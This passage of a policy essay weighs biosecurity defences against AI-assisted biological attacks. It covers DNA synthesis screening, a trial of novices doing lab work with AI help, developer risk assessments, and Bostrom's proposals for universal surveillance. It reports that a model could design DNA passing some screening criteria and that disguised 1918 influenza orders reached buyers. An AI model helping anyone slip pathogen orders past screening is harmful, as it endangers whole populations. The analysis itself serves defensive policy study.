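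Companies that do screen can also make mistakes. In a test that the FBI approved in 2023, Esvelt and two colleagues ordered lightly disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them. AI could also help attackers disguise their orders. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, the model could design DNA that got past some screening criteria, but it met all the requirements of the test for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that the test is strong evidence of whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

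A customer whom one company refuses can try another. Suppose that 20 companies each catch 95 per cent of dangerous orders and err independently. An attacker who approaches all of them has a 64 per cent chance that at least one will fill the order. If a refusal by any company immediately led all the others to refuse, his chance would be 5 per cent. In July 2025, the American government's AI Action Plan proposed a system for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

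Sharing could leave a scientist whom one company refused by mistake unable to buy DNA anywhere. It also achieves little if all the companies use the same software, because an order that gets past one will get past the rest. An attacker then gains nothing by trying a second company, and the only remedy is better software.

Bostrom's proposal of a few closely monitored providers would go further, because inspectors could check every provider often and each provider would see a larger share of any customer's purchases. Software corrections would also reach the whole industry quickly.

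Laboratories can already buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the proposal would require governments to control the machines, or their chemical supplies, as well as the companies. Making DNA is also much easier than making advanced chips, and a company in a country outside the agreement would have a strong reason to enter the market if the permitted providers became slow or expensive. Scientists might object to letting a few companies see all their designs, although some screening systems already use encryption to check an order without revealing it.

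No screening would stop someone who already had a pathogen. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a scientist at an American army laboratory, who had no need to order anything or go anywhere. For people like him, the useful approach is to monitor the activity itself, through inspections and controls in laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens.

### Other materials and equipment

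Most laboratory equipment has many manufacturers and a large second-hand market. Drug companies, breweries and universities use much of the same machinery. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 governments coordinate their export controls, asks its members to license sales of equipment that could help a chemical or biological weapons programme, but many countries that make such equipment are not members.

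These controls can slow a large programme and make it more visible, but a team of five might need nothing unusual. Governments would have to track millions of ordinary purchases to stop it, and the team could easily switch from a supplier in one country to a supplier in another. Ordinary equipment is therefore a poor chokepoint for a small biological attack, just as glass and batteries are for easy nukes.

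### What 153 beginners could do in a laboratory

An attacker with the right materials would still need practical skill, which can't be shipped across a border or seized there. AI might provide some of that skill, as Amodei fears.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers chose 77 at random to use the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

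Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI got further in most of the procedures, and combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range for that estimate was 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

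The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in 2025. It's weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

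Hong and colleagues also made the work easier than a real attack by providing a fully equipped laboratory and dividing the process into separate tasks. An attacker in an unmonitored country would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and complete the whole process. The study was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks of half-day sessions and could not work together or ask an expert. Five people completed the core tasks in that time without any AI, so a group with a year and one trained member would presumably have a much better chance.

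### Risk assessments of later models

The models in the trial were more than a year old by the end of 2026. Anthropic assesses its newer models against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

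Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, although the company says this is hard to determine with confidence. The model scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, on which experts averaged 0.22. It also scored above Anthropic's threshold for concern on two long exercises in planning how to obtain a pathogen.

The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold. The model produced few original ideas and showed poor judgement about strategy, and some of the figures it gave were guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge its advice tended to catch the mistakes, while others included them in their plans. Such mistakes would seriously handicap an isolated beginner, who would have nobody to point them out.

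Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from Anthropic's assessment in which teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan. In one of its two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but he isn't convinced that such tests would give warning of a sudden leap in ability.

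These assessments don't contradict the trial, because Anthropic mostly tested knowledge and planning, while Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do the hands-on work. In 2025, high scores on the first did not lead to much success at the second. Newer models have more knowledge and may be better at teaching, so the trial's result could already be out of date. Only another trial with current models would show whether practical skill is still a serious obstacle.

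If laboratory skill is an obstacle to a biological attack, it hinders people in the unmonitored country as much as people elsewhere. But governments could not prevent attacks by restricting who acquires that skill. Universities in nearly every country teach biology, and a student learning to grow cells for cancer research acquires much the same skills as one who intends harm.

### What outsiders can see inside a gap

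An unmonitored country can provide the last input, unobserved time, only if outsiders are not watching either. Outsiders have sometimes detected weapons programmes through trade. In 1995, United Nations inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Its hospitals could not have used so much, and Iraq admitted that year that it had run a biological weapons programme. In 2003, American and British intelligence found that a ship bound for Libya was carrying parts for machines that enrich uranium, and the authorities diverted it to Italy.

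Both programmes belonged to states and needed unusual quantities or unusual goods. A small team's purchases might look like those of any modest laboratory. Outsiders would be more likely to detect preparations for an attack that required a rare input, because every order for it would deserve attention. A chokepoint is therefore useful for finding attackers as well as for denying them supplies.

Intelligence agencies have missed much larger efforts. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological weapons programme, and Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. An American commission reported in 2005 that Al-Qaeda's biological work in Afghanistan was further advanced than intelligence agencies had believed before the invasion. Al-Qaeda was already one of their main targets, so a group they had never heard of could probably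 have hidden even more.

Governments observing from outside have also suspected weapons where there may have been none. In August 1998, the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan with missiles because officials believed it was linked to nerve gas production. The evidence later looked very doubtful. Governments that rely on outside observation must sometimes choose between ignoring a weak warning about a terrible weapon and risking an attack on a country by mistake.

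Network data could help detect attackers while they use foreign services. A closed AI developer can see what its customers ask, and a cloud company knows who rents its servers, though not always what they do with them. A group that runs downloaded weights on its own computer leaves neither kind of record. Releasing a capable model's weights therefore gives attackers a source of advice and removes one of the best ways to detect them.

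### Which inputs every supplier would have to control

Fissile material needs to be controlled everywhere it is produced or stored, because one careless or corrupt site could supply a group anywhere with material for a bomb. If biological attacks depend on synthetic DNA, DNA companies and the makers of synthesis machines need to be controlled everywhere too. This would require every supplier to screen its customers, or every country to refuse parcels from suppliers that did not, but it would not require governments to watch every citizen.

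If a model is dangerous enough, every developer able to train one must also refrain from publishing its weights. In late 2026 those developers are mostly in the United States and China, and neither government has shown much interest in stopping them from publishing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban on open models during the summer and decided against it. Controls on chips could keep the number of capable developers small for a while, but more will be able to build a model of any given ability as training becomes cheaper.

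DNA is a better chokepoint than model weights for biological attacks. An attacker needs a new delivery of DNA for each new weapon, so if a company fails to screen its orders, governments can reduce the danger again by closing it. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no later agreement can take them back. Limits on publishing weights must therefore be in place before the first dangerous release, while DNA screening would still be worth introducing afterwards.

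An agreement among suppliers would also be easier to keep than one among all countries. If each of 190 governments had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its promise, and they acted independently, the chance that all of them did would be 15 per cent. If ten countries contained all the important suppliers, the chance would be 90 per cent. A government that refused to put its citizens under surveillance might then do little harm, provided that it let inspectors into its DNA companies. But a single company that shipped DNA to anyone who paid could endanger the whole world, even if its government watched every citizen.

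## What universal monitoring would itself have to achieve

Conclusion 7 is that coverage must be universal. People who accept it because incomplete monitoring leaves too much risk should also ask how much risk would remain if every country took part. No system catches everyone, and an attacker whom the police miss in a monitored country is as dangerous as one in a country without monitoring.

### How few attacks the monitors could miss

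If ten attacks a year would otherwise succeed, full coverage with 99 per cent interception still leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe within 50 years. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the expected number of misses among those 500 attacks must be no more than about 0.01, which is a miss rate of one in 50,000.

| Successes per year without monitoring (L) | 50-year risk with full coverage and 99% interception | Misses allowed if the risk is to stay below 1% |
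|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1 in 50 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 1 in 50,000 |

If no attackers relocate, gaps in coverage have the same effect as missed attacks. A gap containing 1 per cent of attackers lets through as many attacks as a system that monitors the whole world and misses 1 per cent. With an L of 0.01, a system with 99 per cent coverage and 99 per cent interception would just meet the target.

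Universal coverage keeps attackers from moving to an unmonitored country, but it does little against very frequent attempts unless the monitors are also nearly perfect. Supporters of universal coverage often stress how many people will soon be able to attack, yet the more such people there are, the less coverage can achieve without extraordinary reliability. Conclusion 7 is therefore most convincing for a threat from a few capable attackers who can move freely. Bostrom's position is consistent because he requires virtually perfect reliability as well as the participation of every state. Calls for universal participation alone omit the reliability requirement, which may be harder to meet.

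In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos imagines hospitals employing a million people who engineer viruses every working day to treat patients. The risk to civilization would stay below 1 per cent over ten years only if each of them had no more than a one in a billion chance per year of ending it. Sotos thinks human nature may make this impossible, and says nobody knows whether anything short of "pervasive and perfect surveillance" could bring the chance to zero.

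Governments would also struggle to find out whether their monitors were good enough. To be 95 per cent confident of a miss rate below one in 50,000, testers would have to stage about 150,000 plots and see the monitors catch every one. The tests might also overstate how well the system works if the monitors knew they were being tested. Bunn (2004) notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that guards at American nuclear plants know when a mock attack is taking place.

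### A camera around every neck

Bostrom's example of very intensive surveillance is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the video and may ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them.

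Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year. In 2019, when he published the paper, this was slightly more than 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, and less than 1 per cent only after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. This discrepancy matters less than whether the cost would fall that far, and he doesn't estimate what the equipment and staff would cost.

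The staff might be affordable. If each person set off one alert a month and each alert took five minutes to review, about four million full-time officers could do the work. But a cost of $140 per person is more than the governments of Madagascar and the Central African Republic spend per person in total, so richer countries would have to cover the cost for them.

Bostrom thinks universal monitoring might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. He also accepts that people who felt they were always being recorded might become guarded and conventional. The blog post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* develops this objection using the work of the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need privacy to form new and unpopular ideas. Everyone would face this harm every day, even if nobody ever attempted an attack.

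### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

If a monitoring system caught all 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual but wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the world's other eight billion people, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter.

In his easy nukes scenario, Bostrom thinks the public would probably give strong support to imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Of every 100 people just above that threshold, about 99 would be innocent.

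The ratio of 100 to 1 assumes that all 8,000 people are plotting at once. If only ten teams of five were preparing attacks, the same error rate would flag 16,000 innocent people for each plotter. The calculation also leaves out time. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 every year, it would produce 40 million false alarms in 50 years. To keep to even that rate while judging everybody once a day, the software could make only one such error in 3.65 million judgements.

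Catching every plotter while flagging so few innocent people would be harder still. Suppose the software gives everyone a suspicion score, and the scores of innocent people and plotters form two bell curves of equal width. To flag only one innocent person in 10,000 and miss only one plotter in 50,000, the system would need the two groups' averages to be almost eight standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women differ by about two. If the groups' averages were four standard deviations apart, a threshold that flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would miss 39 per cent of plotters. A threshold that missed one plotter in 50,000 would flag 54 per cent of innocent people, or more than four billion.

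In the Panopticon, however, a false alarm might lead only to a question from an officer rather than to prison, and further checks could clear most people quickly. Bostrom also suggests barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment, or requiring only people on a list to wear tags. But any check that clears innocent people might also clear a plotter. If 80 million people set off alerts and 8,000 of them were plotters, only about one alert in 10,000 would be real, and officers might stop expecting to find anything. A list would miss anyone who had never attracted suspicion.

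Public support is also least likely where universal coverage matters most. With easy nukes, the loss of a few cities would warn the survivors, but with moderately easy bio-doom, the first successful attack could be the catastrophe itself. Bostrom acknowledges that the will to take strong preventive action may never appear without such clear evidence.

### Weak links among the monitors

Governments would want to exempt people such as spies, soldiers and weapons scientists from surveillance, because recordings of their work would be valuable to an enemy. Stanford News (2017) reports that 5.1 million Americans, about 1.5 per cent of the population, held security clearances in 2014. If governments exempted the same share of people everywhere, 120 million people would be unmonitored. With an L of 10, the miss rate would be 750 times the permitted rate even if these people were no more dangerous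 than anyone else. Some would have far better access to pathogens than the average person, as did the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

An attacker could also get a job as a monitor. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In a database of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards were responsible for 41 per cent. These figures show that hiring guards creates a new group of potential thieves, though not that guards do more harm than good, because outsiders might have stolen much more without them. In 1984, after death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials strengthened her security against attackers from outside, but two of her own guards killed her.

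The harm a corrupt employee could do would depend on the job. If the system sent each alert to one of four million officers at random, a conspirator among them would almost never receive an alert about his own group. An engineer who could change the software, or an official who kept the list of exempt people, might hide an entire group. The weakest-link rule therefore fits the few people with access to the whole system better than the millions who review alerts.

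A government could attack under the protection of its own monitors. Even if every country belonged to the system, a state's police would be unlikely to report a secret laboratory run by their own ministry. Close surveillance of Soviet citizens did not stop the Soviet Union's own biological weapons programme. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would prevent attacks by states and thinks it might make them more likely. He also considers rulers who might kill much of their own population to keep power. An AI police force could remove their fear of revolt, and robots could replace the workers they killed. But he adds that such a police force would let them stay in power without killing so many people.

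Lastly, monitors everywhere could make the same mistake. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards to nuclear sites could increase the danger. *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three proposed mechanisms: errors that affect the whole system, guards who leave the work to one another, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in that paper supported two of them, including system-wide errors.

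If every country used the same program, a flaw that hid one kind of plot would hide it everywhere, and attackers who found the flaw would not need to relocate. Yet giving each country its own program could be worse. Suppose L is 10 and each program has a 5 per cent chance of containing such a flaw but is otherwise perfect. With one shared program, the chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent. With a separate program for each country, about one country in twenty has the flaw, and attackers there make a catastrophe practically certain. Separate programs are useful when two of them check the same person, because a plotter must then get past both. If each has a 5 per cent chance of missing him and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss him is 0.25 per cent.

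### What a world government might do with the system

The other countries might need a world government to bring in reluctant states and inspect their laboratories. Bostrom concedes that this would create a "single point of failure", because no independent state would remain to resist if the wrong people took control. Even if a well-meaning government built a surveillance system for emergencies and left it switched off, a later government could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

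Maxwell Tabarrok, in *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), argues that a government capable of universal monitoring could increase the total risk of catastrophe. To prevent attacks for centuries, it would first have to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. It might hold back harmless technology because a society that never changes is easier to control. It might also develop dangerous weapons to keep its lead over potential rebels. Tabarrok adds that the power to solve a problem doesn't guarantee the will to solve it. Many governments could end wasteful farm subsidies but keep them because a small, well-organised group benefits.

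The historical evidence supports Tabarrok's concern, though we can't infer from it how likely such a disaster would be. The famine that Mao's government caused between 1959 and 1961 killed perhaps 30 million people, about 1 per cent of the world's population. That is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent, but Mao ruled only one country, and people under a world government would have nowhere to flee.

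Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He also says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only a narrow power, to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and to resolve disputes that could devastate civilization. A government might still turn the same cameras on peaceful protesters. To guard against this, he proposes dividing control of the system among independent bodies, though he leaves open how likely this is to work.

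Whether Tabarrok is right about the total risk depends on how much closing the last gap in coverage would lower it. With an L of 0.01, 99 per cent interception and no relocation, going from 95 per cent to full coverage lowers the 50-year risk by about 2.4 percentage points. If the world government needed for full coverage had more than a 2.4 per cent chance of causing an equally bad disaster, it would do more harm than good. If every attacker could relocate freely, full coverage would lower the risk by almost 39 points, and a much larger risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

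### Smaller systems with internal checks

Governments could avoid some of these problems by monitoring fewer people. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would flag 800,000 people if it watched everyone, but only 18 if it watched just the roughly 180,000 experienced genetic researchers whom Sotos counted. Governments could also control the inputs attackers need. Bostrom also suggests better systems for whistleblowers. If AI let untrained people do the specialists' work, monitoring the specialists would no longer be enough.

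CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* reports Sagan's view that American programmes for screening people with access to nuclear materials are effective but "not perfect", and that success can breed complacency. Requiring two people for any critical task can limit the harm from a corrupt employee. Bunn notes that this is routine in handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's weapons guards use three people. He agrees with Sagan that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor, but it also has enough people to follow such rules.

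The two-person rule can fail if someone coerces both people. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where it took two managers to open the vault. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the managers to help.

Under Bostrom's plan for divided control, the surveillance system would work only with the permission of several independent bodies, and each would see no more than it needed. Requiring all of them to agree would create another weakest-link problem. If there were five bodies and each approved 99 per cent of justified requests, about 5 per cent of those requests would fail. Requiring approval from any three of the five would reduce the failures to about one justified request in 100,000. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9 per cent.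 These figures assume that the bodies are independent, but a dictator might replace the members of all five in a week.

Several different defences could also be more reliable together than any one could be alone. If monitoring, control of inputs and containment after release each missed one attack in 37, and their failures were independent, only about one attack in 50,000 would get through all three. For this reason, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* favours overlapping layers, and it warns that a surveillance system that seemed to work might lead governments to neglect the other defences.

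That would keep the 50-year risk to 1 per cent even with an L of 10. If 5 per cent of attackers lived where there was no monitoring but still faced the other two defences, and nobody relocated, the risk would be only 2.7 per cent. If every attacker moved there without difficulty, it would be 31 per cent. The risk would also be higher if skilled attackers found a method that defeated several defences at once, such as a pathogen that needed none of the controlled inputs and spread despite masks and filters.
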